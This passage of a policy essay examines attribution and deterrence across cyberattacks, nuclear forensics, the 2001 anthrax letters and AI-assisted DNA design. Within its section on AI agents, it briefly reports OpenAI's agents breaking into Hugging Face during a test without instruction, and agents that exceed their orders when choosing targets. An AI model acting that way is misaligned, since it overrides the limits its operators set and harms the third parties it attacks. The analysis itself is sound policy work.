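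β = pᵢ·πᵢ ÷ (p₁·π₁ + p₂·π₂ + … + pₙ·πₙ)

Here p is the chance that an attacker uses an opportunity to attack, and π is the chance that the attack produces the signal the defender has seen.

The main result follows from that fraction. If one attacker becomes more aggressive, its p rises and every other attacker looks less guilty after each signal. The defender becomes less willing to retaliate against the others, so they attack more often too. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a government cannot deter its enemies one at a time. If the United States concentrates on China and Russia, smaller powers attack more often, which makes it harder to attribute attacks to China and Russia.

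In the model, investigators can make three kinds of error, all of which have happened in practice. In 2018, the Democratic National Committee raised a false alarm when it reported an attempted Russian intrusion that was actually a security test by the party's Michigan branch. Iran failed to detect the Stuxnet worm for over a year and blamed its broken centrifuges on faulty parts or bad engineering. In 1998, the Pentagon misidentified intruders in its networks as Iraqi and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before finding that three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel were responsible.

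One might expect any reduction in these errors to improve deterrence, but in the model some improvements make it worse.

| Change in the defender's information | Effect on deterrence |
|---|---|
| Fewer false alarms | Improves |
| More attacks detected, with the attacker always identified correctly | Improves |
| More attacks detected, when detection and identification are independent | Improves |
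| Attacks that used to point to the wrong attacker now go unnoticed | Improves |
| More attacks detected, but the new ones are especially hard to attribute | Can worsen |
| Conclusive proof in some cases that were already strong enough for retaliation | Can worsen |

To illustrate how detection can backfire, Baliga and colleagues imagine Iran as the defender and Israel and Saudi Arabia as possible attackers. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 per cent sure who attacked. Israel takes 80 per cent of its opportunities to attack and Saudi Arabia takes 50 per cent. Iran misses a third of each country's attacks. The other two-thirds of Israel's attacks look Israeli. Of Saudi Arabia's attacks, a third look Israeli and a third look Saudi.

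An attack that looks Israeli then has a 76 per cent chance of being Israeli, which is just enough for Iran to retaliate. One that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. Suppose Iran begins to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only a 38 per cent chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia, which responds by attacking at every opportunity. Because some of those attacks look Israeli, the chance that an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli falls to 62 per cent. Iran stops retaliating against Israel as well, and both countries end up attacking whenever they can.

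The other backfire needs only one attacker. In a hypothetical example, the United States suspects North Korea whenever it sees a certain kind of intrusion, though some of these signals are false alarms. North Korea attacks at a quarter of its opportunities, and the United States retaliates after two-thirds of the signals. American investigators then learn to recognise a piece of code that only North Korea uses, and find it in a quarter of North Korean attacks. The United States always retaliates when they find the code. But a signal without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States retaliates after only a third of those. North Korea responds by attacking at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

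Tracing agents through their providers could have a similar effect. If governments came to expect an account record after every serious attack by a particular state, an attack without one would look less like that state's work, which would benefit an attacker with a private model. The first backfire is a reason for caution about the canary protocol, which can produce a long list of possible accounts. Police can, however, investigate such a list without punishing anyone on it.

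The model also gives a reason to doubt that indictments help deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that adding a more destructive form of retaliation always improves deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it because an uncertain defender will be tempted to choose the milder one. A government that can always announce charges against officers it will never arrest can easily avoid doing anything more difficult. However, a more severe threat against espionage might not have been believable anyway.

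In the model, all attackers attack less if the defender can commit in advance to a policy of retaliation. The best policy concentrates on the attackers who are easiest to deter, rather than simply threatening the most aggressive. Attackers are easiest to deter either because their attacks are easy to attribute or because a little more retaliation would change their minds. The best policy may also call for less retaliation after especially ambiguous attacks.

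These results depend on y never being negative, meaning that a defender certain of the attacker's identity would always be willing to retaliate. The history of state espionage suggests otherwise. For example, the United States confidently named Russia's foreign intelligence service and still chose a limited response. Attackers in the model also know how good the defender's investigators are, which real attackers have to guess.

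### Why espionage is a poor guide to destructive attacks

In the early 2000s, hackers stole US Army helicopter specifications and Air Force flight-planning software in a series of intrusions known as Titan Rain. Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* attributes the lack of American retaliation to the difficulty of identifying who was responsible. Another reason is that governments all spy, so they tolerate it from each other. After Chinese hackers took the personnel files of millions of American government employees in 2015, James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, said you had to salute them for it.

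A government has much more reason to respond when an attack destroys things or kills people. In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan treat attribution as a process of reducing uncertainty rather than a yes-or-no question, and argue that it is partly political because how hard a government looks depends on what is at stake. A few analysts might spend some months on a theft of documents, but a mass killing would occupy every intelligence agency of the victim and its allies, so t would be much higher.

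Jon Lindsay made a related argument the same year in *Tipping the Scales*. Successful attacks on low-value targets are weak evidence about whether high-value targets are safe, since defenders are more willing to investigate and punish attackers when more is at stake. Ambitious attacks also require more deception, which gives the attacker more chances to make a mistake. On Lindsay's account, deterrence fails for almost all targets but works for the most important ones, so we should expect many small, anonymous attacks and very few large ones.

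No government is known to have killed large numbers of people in another country through a cyberattack. The most damaging attack so far was probably NotPetya, malware that Russian military intelligence released against Ukraine in June 2017. Ukraine was already at war with Russian-backed forces and had little ability to retaliate against Russia. The United States and Britain publicly blamed Russia eight months later, and US prosecutors charged Russian officers in 2020.

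This restraint may have causes other than fear of retaliation. A government that wants to kill people already has bombs, which are more predictable than malware, and it seldom has a motive to kill foreigners on a large scale in peacetime. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese state hackers had broken into the networks of US energy, water and transport companies, apparently to prepare for disruption in a future conflict. Their restraint since then could be a result of deterrence, but it would look the same if China were waiting for a war. Once a war began, the victim would already be retaliating, so the threat of more retaliation might not deter much.

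Nuclear threats may extend to some of these attacks. In 2018, the United States declared that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a devastating non-nuclear attack, which could include a cyberattack. Retaliation on that scale requires more certainty about who attacked. Greater anger after a mass killing raises y, the value of hitting the right country, but war against the wrong one would be a catastrophe. Investigators might be much surer than they were about GTG-1002 and still not be sure enough for a president to act.

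### Cheap, deniable and hard to control

First, agents reduce the number of people a campaign needs. If ten hackers' work now takes one or two, smaller states and contractors can mount attacks that only large intelligence services could manage before. Otto's report on Anthropic's findings describes two Chinese undergraduates who used Claude to look for unknown security flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. In the model, each additional capable suspect makes the others look less guilty, so the large services would draw less suspicion even if their own methods stayed the same.

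Agents that work more independently may also leave fewer signs of the people behind them. Investigators could see GTG-1002's working hours because humans had to approve each stage. An agent that needed no approval could work through the night and on holidays, so investigators could no longer infer its operators' working hours from its activity.

Even when investigators know whose agent carried out an attack, they may not know whether anyone ordered it. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test without anyone at OpenAI telling them to. A government could offer the same excuse after a deliberate attack, and the victim would have to decide whether to punish what might have been an accident. If the victim is inclined to accept the excuse, r falls even when t is 1.

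Cyberattacks can also cause genuine accidents. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine to companies such as the Danish shipping line Maersk and the American drug maker Merck, and it reached firms in Russia too. An agent that chooses its own targets could exceed its orders in less predictable ways. The threat of punishment cannot deter a result that the attacker did not foresee, but it can make a government more careful about releasing the agent. What Nye calls entanglement can have the same effect, since the attack might hit its own country's banks and power stations.

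Governments could try to remove the excuse by announcing that they will hold a state responsible for whatever its agents do, intended or not. That would give the state a strong reason to control its agents. It would also commit the victim to retaliate after some real accidents, which is dangerous when the other side has nuclear weapons and believes it has done nothing wrong. A government could take less risk by demanding that the state stop the agent, help repair the damage and hand over its logs, and retaliate only if it refuses.

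## Nuclear forensics and threats against suppliers

Threats don't work on terrorists with nothing to lose, but such terrorists cannot produce plutonium or highly enriched uranium themselves, so they depend on a state that can for a nuclear attack. Governments have therefore tried indirect deterrence, threatening whoever could arm the terrorists.

A threat against states could in principle cover every way terrorists might get a nuclear bomb, because each depends on a state's deliberate act or negligence. The Wilson Center's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* lists three: a state gives them a weapon, they steal a weapon or the material for one, or they build a device from material they got illegally.

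After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, President George W. Bush said that the United States would hold the country accountable if it passed nuclear weapons or material to terrorists. In February 2008, the national security adviser, Stephen Hadley, extended the threat to any state that supported or enabled such terrorists. Levi's *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism* (2008) points out that this seemed to include states that lost material by accident. *Deterrence of Nuclear Terror* (2011) argues for a "negligence doctrine" of retaliating against the state whose material the terrorists used, even if it lost the material by accident.

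A government has so much to lose that even a small chance of retaliation may deter it. Suppose it values an attack on its enemy at 100 and its own survival at 5,000. It will refuse to supply the weapon if t·r, the chance that the victim both traces the weapon and overthrows the government, exceeds 2 per cent. If t, the chance of tracing the weapon, is only 50 per cent, then r, the chance of overthrow once it is traced, need only be just over 4 per cent. Tracing can therefore be fairly poor and still deter a deliberate transfer, but the victim needs much better evidence to avoid attacking the wrong country.

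### Matching material to its source

Nuclear forensics is the study of nuclear material to find out where it came from. Before 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union stopped testing weapons in the atmosphere, American scientists collected the fallout from Soviet tests. Levi's *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism* (2004) explains that the scientists considered a range of possible bomb designs and inferred from the debris what the bombs contained. Laboratories now also use forensics on material seized from smugglers, according to The National Interest's *The Evolving Missions of Technical Nuclear Forensics* (2021).

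The method works because no sample is completely pure. The mine, the refinery, the enrichment plant and the chemical separation each leave impurities, in a combination that is nearly unique to the source (Washington Times, 2007). The proportions of different isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) also depend on how a plant or reactor produced the material. Laboratories measure these properties and compare them with samples and records from known sources. After an explosion only debris remains, so scientists must first work out what the original material was like.

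Investigators can match nuclear material to its source only if that source is already on file, as with a DNA database. Levi calls the incomplete collection of foreign samples a fundamental limitation, and completing it would require states to share information about their stockpiles. The United States was better placed to recognise North Korean material, because international inspectors had spent years at North Korea's main nuclear site and American scientists had collected debris from the 2006 test. But other countries had reactors of the same design, so investigators would have had to rule them out.

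Even a perfect match shows only where the material came from, not whether a president approved the transfer or a guard sold it. Baxter (2015), in *The False Hope of Nuclear Forensics?*, also questions whether the results would arrive in time to be useful.

*Nuclear Attribution as Deterrence*, a Stanford University paper, found the technology well developed but not foolproof, and argued that it provided little deterrence, partly because governments had publicised it too little. Levi suggested tracing even small amounts of smuggled material and announcing the results, so that North Korea could see the method work. Repeated failures, however, would undermine confidence in it. Exaggerating what the method can do is also dangerous, because after an attack the public would expect a culprit at once and might push a president into a hasty war.

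### The case that a supplier would be found out

Lieber and Press (2013), in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, argue that a state that did so could not expect to stay anonymous. A leader would give terrorists a bomb only if he expected to hide his part in the attack, because a leader who did not fear retaliation could use his own missiles. He would stay hidden only if investigators failed to identify the terrorists or to connect them with him.

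For the first of these steps, Lieber and Press used records of more than 18,000 terrorist attacks between 1998 and 2008 (The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism?*). The records list a culprit for 40 per cent of attacks that killed no more than four people, and for 73 per cent of those that killed over 100 (Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013)). They list one for 36 of the 37 attacks (97 per cent) that killed ten or more people in the United States and the territory of its major allies.

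Lieber and Press think that connecting the terrorists with their sponsor would then be easy. A leader would entrust a bomb only to a capable group that he had worked with for years. Pakistan would not choose Hezbollah, which Iran sponsors, and Iran would not choose the Pakistan-based group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Most state-sponsored groups have only one or two sponsors. In 2013, Pakistan was the only country on Lieber and Press's list of sponsors that had a nuclear weapon or enough material to make one.

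They also think the debate about attribution focuses too much on laboratories. The Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* explains that investigators usually solve terrorist attacks with intercepted calls, informants and tips from allies. In an exchange with readers of *The Sham of All Fears*, a summary of the research, Press noted that the United States had firmly attributed the attacks of 11 September 2001 to al-Qaeda well before the group claimed them.

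The figures are good evidence that mass killers rarely stay anonymous. But 37 attacks is a small sample, and the true rate could plausibly be as low as 86 per cent. Some groups also claim credit for their attacks, which makes them easier to identify than a group trying to protect a sponsor. More importantly, the figures cover the people who carried out the attacks and do not measure how often investigators discover a secret supplier. The argument that a supplier would be identified therefore depends on the short list of suspects.

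The list of suspects can change. The United States put North Korea back on its own list of state sponsors of terrorism in 2017, and Iran has since enriched uranium to near weapons grade. A longer list makes each suspect look less likely to be guilty, as in the model of deterrence with imperfect attribution.

A state might also admit that the bomb was its own but blame a rogue official. Press replied that no leader would stake his life on his enemies' mercy, and that an adviser who proposed this excuse would probably hang. Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, objected that the supplier might really be an individual, such as the Pakistani scientist A.Q. Khan. In 2004, Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. Pakistan's government said that he had acted without its approval and pardoned him, and the United States kept Pakistan as an ally. The excuse would be much harder to accept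 after the destruction of a city, but Khan's case shows that it can work when the victim needs that state's help.

### Theft and the incentive to hide it

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation accepts that a deliberate transfer is very unlikely, but thinks terrorists could more plausibly steal the material. The world had about 1.39 million kilograms of highly enriched uranium at the time. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Global Terrorism and Nuclear Proliferation after 9/11* also considers theft more likely, mainly from poorly guarded sites in Russia and Pakistan.

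A threat of retaliation does little to prevent theft. Levi points out that Russia and Pakistan already fear that terrorists could use a stolen bomb on Moscow or Islamabad, so the threat of American retaliation gives them little additional reason to improve security. Russia also wouldn't believe a threat of military attack over stolen uranium, since it could destroy the United States in return. Economic threats are more credible but much weaker.

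Levi's strongest objection concerns the hours after a theft, when the state should be asking other countries for help. Suppose that a state discovers that a bomb is missing. If it stays silent, there is a 40 per cent chance that terrorists will use the bomb abroad, and if it asks for help, the chance falls to 30 per cent. Retaliation would cost the state 500. If it stays silent, investigators have a 20 per cent chance of tracing the bomb, so the expected punishment is

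0.4 × 0.2 × 500 = 40

If the supplier reports the theft, everyone will know where the bomb came from. With a 0.3 chance of an attack and a punishment of 500, its expected punishment is 150. The threat gives the supplier a reason to stay silent, even though reporting would make an attack less likely.

Levi therefore wanted the United States to rule out retaliation against most countries for stolen material and to promise not to punish a state that reported a theft. America's allies would have to make the same promise, or Russia might not report a theft for fear of French retaliation. The United States could still put pressure on careless states before any theft, for example by refusing to sell them sensitive technology.

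North Korea was the exception, because Levi thought its leaders might sell a bomb if they did not fear the consequences. He recommended threatening to retaliate on strong but imperfect evidence, whether or not the leaders had authorised the transfer, but to respond more mildly if they helped to stop the attack. He advised against overthrowing the government in retaliation, because if North Korea had supplied several bombs, the United States would need its leaders' help to find the rest, and leaders who expected to be overthrown would have no reason to help.

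No terrorist group has ever set off a nuclear weapon. Threats against suppliers may be the reason, but the same would be true if no government had ever wanted to give terrorists such a weapon.

### Why AI suppliers are harder to threaten

If a state gives away a kilogram of plutonium, a careful inventory will show that it is missing. An inventory may not reveal the theft of an AI model, because the thief can copy the files and leave the originals in place. A single leak could also arm any number of groups. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, regard the release of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) as irreversible.

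Publishers of open-weight models usually identify themselves, but they may not know the attacker or intend any harm. Millions of other people may have the same files, so identifying the model does little to show who used it, whereas identifying a bomb's plutonium could narrow the search to one country. Investigators may not even be able to identify the model, as Hugging Face found after the July intrusion.

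Threats can influence a publisher's decision to release a model, but they cannot undo a release. When the developer of the hacking tool ARTEX withdrew it, dozens of copies and variants remained in circulation.

An attack may also have many suppliers. The intruder at the South Korean banks, for example, combined tools and models from five suppliers. Suppose each supplier saves 30 by skipping safety checks, and victims have a 50 per cent chance of winning damages of 100. A sole supplier would expect to pay 50, so it would do the checks. If a court divided the damages equally among five suppliers, each would expect to pay 10, so none would do the checks.

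Courts could make every supplier liable for all the damages from a catastrophe, but then the developer of a minor tool might owe the full amount. Even so, no company could pay for thousands of deaths. Because bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, a legal threat against it is weaker than a military threat against a government.

Some suppliers are still easy enough to find:

| Supplier | Link to the attacker | What a threat might persuade it to do | Main weakness |
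|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a hosted model | Account and request logs | Check customers and block dangerous requests | Attackers can run open-weight models themselves |
| Computing service | Account and payment records | Check who rents large amounts of hardware | Small models can run on private machines |
| State that shelters the attackers | Their presence on its territory | Arrest or expel them | Powerful states can resist the threat |

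Providers and computing services are the most promising targets for this kind of threat, because they have businesses to protect and courts can reach them. If fear of a lawsuit makes a provider check its customers, an attacker may fail to get access. Deterring providers with the threat of punishment can therefore work as deterrence by denial against attackers.

The record of threats against states that shelter terrorists is less encouraging. Leah cites the invasions of Iraq and Afghanistan as evidence that the United States would carry out such a threat. But the United States had warned the Taliban before September 2001 that it would hold them responsible for attacks by Osama bin Laden, and they kept sheltering him.

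AI companies have the same incentive to hide a theft. A company that discovers the theft of a dangerous model should warn the authorities at once, but it has less reason to do so if the warning will later be used as evidence against it. A law could penalise poor security while reducing the penalty for companies that report promptly. Unlike a government with a missing bomb, the company cannot expect anyone to recover every copy of the model.

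### Deterrence for states, restricted access for terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, proposes deterrence to restrain the intent of rival states and nonproliferation to limit the capabilities of terrorists and other rogue actors. They also expect AI to make attacks harder to trace, which is another reason not to rely on punishing terrorists afterwards.

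Their deterrence proposal concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* summarises the argument that states would stop a rival from racing to build it by launching cyberattacks on its data centres, or even by bombing them or their power supply. Such sabotage is closer to denial than to punishment. It requires states to know what their rivals are building, but not to trace an anonymous attack. The proposal therefore offers little help against a government that secretly directs agents at another country's hospitals.

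To counter terrorists, Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to guard advanced AI chips as they guard enriched uranium. They also want companies to protect model weights and check their customers, and developers to be liable for harm.

The division resembles American thinking after September 2001. In June 2002, Bush said that the promise of massive retaliation "means nothing against shadowy terrorist networks". Levi replied in *Issues in Science and Technology* in 2004 that better forensics could make deterrence useful against nuclear terrorism, but had become more cautious by 2008. Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, accepts that motivated terrorists are hard to deter but thinks laws can deter the people who help them.

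These objections also apply to the AI proposal, because a strict division between rival states and terrorists leaves out people and companies that are neither. Liability for developers is itself a threat against suppliers, so restricting terrorists' access depends partly on deterring everyone who could provide it.

Keeping dangerous models from being published also depends on rival states. Chinese companies publish some of the most capable open-weight models, and American rules for American companies cannot stop a terrorist from downloading them. A threat to punish China for an attack with such a model would be even harder to believe than a threat against Russia over stolen uranium, since the publisher would have broken no Chinese law and the attacker could be anyone. But a terrorist could use the same model against Shanghai, so China has its own reason to keep the most dangerous models from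 being published.

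## The anthrax letters of 2001 and the tracing of engineered organisms

Threats against nuclear suppliers concern attackers who must get their material from someone else, but a scientist who works with a dangerous germ already has it. Such an insider is easy to arrest and has a career and his liberty to lose, so deterrence depends on t, the chance that investigators trace the attack to him. The best-known test is the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI eventually blamed on a scientist at a US Army laboratory.

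### Five deaths and a seven-year investigation

In September and October 2001, somebody mailed at least five envelopes of anthrax spores to American news organisations and two US senators. At least 22 people fell ill and five died, two of them postal workers. About 10,000 others took antibiotics as a precaution, and one contaminated mail centre stayed shut until March 2005.

The Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010) describes how little evidence the investigators had. They swabbed 621 mailboxes for spores and took nearly a year to find the one used to send the letters, across the street from Princeton University. The envelopes had no fingerprints, and the only human DNA came from an FBI technician. Over seven years, the team spent more than 600,000 hours on the case, conducted over 10,000 interviews and looked into 1,040 people.

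In August 2002, the public learnt that one of those people was Steven Hatfill, who had worked at the army's infectious disease institute in Maryland from 1997 to 1999. He had access there to the Ames strain, the type of anthrax in the letters. In 2001 he had also filled several prescriptions for an antibiotic that treats anthrax, although he had a persistent infection that would account for them. He was innocent, and the government later paid him several million dollars to settle a lawsuit.

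Better genetic tests cleared Hatfill. Laboratories around the world held the Ames strain, so identifying it did not narrow the search enough. But the spores in the letters included variants with distinctive mutations. Scientists developed tests for four of these and looked for them in samples from laboratories that had the strain. As in nuclear forensics, they could find a match only if they had a sample from the right source. By 2007, the FBI had concluded that the spores descended from those in RMR-1029, a single flask at the army institute. Hatfill had never had access to the rooms where the institute kept it.

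Bruce Ivins, an anthrax researcher, had created and maintained the flask's contents. According to the Department of Justice, he worked alone in the laboratory late at night just before each mailing, which was unusual for him, and he could not explain why. The vaccine programme he had devoted his career to was failing until the letters revived it. The mailbox stood outside a building that housed a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. The FBI investigated everyone else with access to the flask and ruled them out.

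The evidence was circumstantial, and no court tested it. Ivins died by suicide in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing to seek an indictment. The department closed the case in February 2010 after concluding that he acted alone.

### What the genetic evidence established

The FBI had asked for an independent review of the science, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that the link to the flask was weaker than the department had stated. The genetic results were consistent with RMR-1029 as the source but did not prove it. The same mutations might have arisen independently in another batch, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility. Its instructions to laboratories had also been too imprecise to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way. The council concluded that the available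 science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from.

The National Research Council did not review the police evidence and took no view on anyone's guilt, but one of its findings bears on the case against Ivins. The Justice Department had ruled out other people with access to the flask partly because it thought they lacked the skill to prepare the material. That reason is doubtful, because the council could draw no significant conclusion about how much skill the attacker needed. The FBI also had other grounds for ruling these people out, such as alibis and laboratory records.

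### The risk an insider runs

Investigators have to trace an insider in two steps, first from the material to a laboratory and then from the laboratory to a person:

t = P(right laboratory) × P(right person, given the laboratory)

If scientists identify the laboratory 90 per cent of the time and the police then identify the person 50 per cent of the time, the insider's chance of being traced, t, is 0.45. Even a perfect genetic test would raise it only to 0.5. Identifying the person depends on records such as door logs, notebooks and inventories, and is harder when many colleagues share access.

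An insider can also interfere with the investigation. The department accused Ivins of giving the FBI questionable samples from his flask in 2002 and of trying to shift the blame to two former colleagues. The council thought the genetic evidence about one disputed sample was weaker than the department had stated.

A scientist considering such an attack in 2001 could reasonably have thought t was low, because the tests that pointed to the flask did not yet exist. But the sender seems to have worried about being identified. The letters bore the date of the 11 September attacks and slogans that suggested Islamist terrorists, and two had a false return address. Fear of being traced apparently influenced how the sender carried out the attack but did not prevent it.

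If the department was right about the motive, this attacker should have been easier to deter than most. Reviving the vaccine programme would have done Ivins little good if the FBI had promptly traced the letters to him. For someone who gains only by staying anonymous, the attack is worthwhile when

q·B·(1 − t) > C + t·r·S

With the figures from the first worked example (q·B = 50, C = 5, r = 0.9 and S = 200), any t above 0.20 deters this attacker. The threshold was 0.25 for an attacker who keeps the gain even if caught.

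Those figures apply only if punishment follows quickly. If the attacker who keeps the gain discounts the future by 10 per cent a year, a punishment of 200 that arrives after seven years is equivalent to one of 103 today, so t has to exceed 0.49 to deter him. If he discounts the future by 50 per cent a year, the punishment is equivalent to only 12, and he would not be deterred even if he were certain to be traced. The FBI's long search for the wrong people therefore weakened the deterrent effect of punishment, at least for anyone who foresaw the delay.

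One attack cannot show how many other scientists held back for fear of being caught. Thousands of Americans work with dangerous pathogens, and no others are known to have used them in a fatal attack, but most presumably never wanted to. Ivins is also a poor example of someone calmly weighing his career against the risk of being caught, since the Justice Department describes severe mental health problems.

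The closest counterpart in AI is an employee of an AI company who can use a powerful model without its usual safeguards. The company can log what its staff do, so tracing should take much less than seven years. OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face intrusion about a week after it ended, although nobody there was trying to hide anything. A malicious employee might know what the logs miss or be able to alter them. Companies can make this harder by giving each employee separate credentials and storing logs where no single employee can change them.

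### Recognising a laboratory by its designs

Nobody had engineered the anthrax in the letters, so investigators had to rely on mutations that arose by chance. An engineered organism offers more clues, because its maker had to choose among many ways to get the same result. A laboratory may have a favourite promoter, the stretch of DNA that switches a gene on, or a usual method of joining pieces together. As with the semantic canaries, the combination of choices can be distinctive even if each one is common. Genetic engineering attribution uses these choices to infer which laboratory probably made a design.

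Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, trained a neural network to identify which laboratory had designed a plasmid, a small DNA molecule that researchers use to carry genes into cells. The plasmids came from Addgene, a repository where laboratories deposit their designs. Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020), in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, used a larger Addgene dataset of 81,834 plasmids from 3,751 laboratories. They grouped laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids into a single "unknown" category, which left 1,314 possible answers. They also avoided splitting plasmids derived from one another between the training and test data, so that the network could not succeed by recognising near copies.

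Later in 2020, a public competition used the same data and drew entries from 299 teams. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022) reported the results in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* and also tested a combination of the four prize-winning entries. Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) took a different approach in *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*. Their method shows which DNA fragments led to a match, so an expert can check whether those fragments are distinctive.

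| System | Right laboratory ranked first | Right laboratory in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Voigt | 48% | 70% |
| Alley and colleagues | 70.1% | 84.7% |
| PlasmidHawk | 76% | 85% |
| Competition winner | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prize-winning entries combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

### From a ranked list to a culprit

These systems would probably do much worse in a real investigation. In the competition, the right answer was always one of the 1,314 categories. Suppose an attacker's laboratory has only a 30 per cent chance of being in the database. A system that ranks the right laboratory first 81.9 per cent of the time would then do so in only about 25 per cent of attacks. If the laboratory is not in the database, the system should answer "unknown", but it may name an innocent laboratory instead.

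The data available for tracing engineered organisms often leave out the most worrying laboratories. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) points out that laboratories working with the most dangerous pathogens are notably absent from repositories such as Addgene, and that data from secret laboratories may be impossible to get. Public data also include too few engineered pathogens to train a reliable tracing system, and a system trained mainly on plasmids would have limited accuracy on pathogens.

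The article suggests trying to identify at least the country of origin, because a secret laboratory may share methods with registered laboratories nearby. When Alley and colleagues tested this on plasmids from outside the United States, a fairly simple model correctly identified the country, out of 33 possibilities, for 75.8 per cent of them. It did worse for countries with few examples.

Investigators also need to know how far to trust each answer. When a well-calibrated system reports 90 per cent confidence, it is right about 90 per cent of the time. After an adjustment, the confidence reported by Alley and colleagues' network differed from its actual accuracy by an average of 1.6 percentage points. For three of the four prize-winning entries in the competition, the average gap was 23.5 points, because entries were scored on their rankings without regard to the stated probabilities.

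A long list of candidates can still help to clear innocent people. A list from the combined prize-winning entries needed 177 candidates to have a 99 per cent chance of including the right laboratory, which would rule out the other 1,137 categories. But if ten people worked at each listed laboratory, the police would have 1,770 possible suspects, more than the FBI looked into over the anthrax letters.

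Even a conclusive match identifies only the designer, who may have had nothing to do with the attack. Laboratories share plasmids, and somebody could steal an organism from its maker. A match might give the police a reason to interview a laboratory's staff and inspect its records. To convict anyone, prosecutors would need evidence of who had the organism and who released it.

### Would better attribution deter anyone?

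Lewis, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution*, argue that better attribution would deter misuse. Some attackers may choose biological weapons because they hope to stay hidden, and better forensics would make it harder to do so. Careless laboratories would also have more reason to fear being held to account for accidents.

Lewis and colleagues add that the method could deter even an attacker who expects to defeat it. Disguising a design takes extra work, which raises C in the deterrence formula, and limits the designer's options, which may lower q. The disguise may also fail, so t stays above zero. The argument is strongest when the attacker is an insider whose laboratory has many designs on file. However, Lewis and colleagues offer no evidence that attribution has deterred anyone.

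They also acknowledge that tracing engineered organisms would not deter several kinds of attacker. It cannot identify someone who releases a natural germ, and it would not worry someone who intends to claim responsibility. Someone whose designs are not in any database would also have little to fear, unless he borrowed heavily from a known laboratory's work.

Researchers have developed and tested these systems on the work of scientists who did not try to hide their authorship, but an attacker might imitate another laboratory's style. A government that believed the resulting attribution could accuse or even attack the wrong country. The possibility of forgery also helps the guilty, because a laboratory that made the organism can claim that somebody framed it. Lewis and colleagues think an imitation could leave its own traces, but they find it hard to predict whether forgers or investigators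 would have the advantage.

### DNA written by AI models

AI-assisted design could weaken these signals, because a model may make choices that used to reveal a scientist's training and habits. If scientists in different countries use the same model, their designs may resemble one another. There appears to be no published test of how much this reduces the accuracy of attribution.

AI models can already design complete viral genomes. *When (DNA) Signatures Aren't Enough* (Hall, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers made nearly 300 AI-designed genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of them worked. AI is also improving attribution. *PlasmidGPT* (2026) presents a model, trained on 153,208 plasmids, that predicts a plasmid's laboratory of origin with state-of-the-art results. The same model can generate new plasmids, so such progress may help forgers as well as investigators.

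A watermark could replace some of the lost evidence. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) adapts SynthID, a watermark for AI-written text, to two models that write DNA six bases at a time. At each step, a secret key assigns ones and zeros to the possible six-base units, and the model becomes slightly more likely to choose units with ones. Anyone with the key can later work out these values from the DNA alone. Ordinary DNA should have about as many ones as zeros, so a large enough excess of ones reveals the watermark.

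The detector found the watermark in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, and Provatas and colleagues estimated that it would wrongly flag fewer than 1 per cent of unmarked sequences. It still worked almost perfectly after random edits at a rate of two per hundred bases. Provatas and colleagues did not test whether the watermark survives deliberate attempts to remove it, or whether the marked DNA functions in a cell.

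Such a watermark can show that a particular model generated the DNA sequence, but investigators would still need the provider's records to find out who asked for it. If the attacker had run an open-weight model privately, there would be no such records and perhaps no watermark. *MARCO* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *GenoTrace* (2026) describe watermarks that carry over to a new model trained on a watermarked model's output.

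In July 2026, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* called for investment in watermarks, better attribution and software that can distinguish AI-written DNA from natural DNA.

### Customer records at DNA suppliers

An AI-written design is harmless until somebody makes the DNA, and many laboratories order their DNA from commercial suppliers. A supplier's records can link a sequence to a customer and a delivery address, whether a person or an AI model designed the sequence.

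In June 2026, scientists, security experts and the chief executives of major AI companies asked Congress to make suppliers of synthetic nucleic acids check their orders and customers and keep records of their sales. Their open letter, which the biotechnology magazine GEN published as *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), argues that records would help investigators when separate orders had each looked harmless. It also asserts that "awareness of traceability itself deters misuse", but gives no evidence. The Danish research on DNA databases offers some support, though it concerned men whom the police had already charged, mostly with far less serious crimes.

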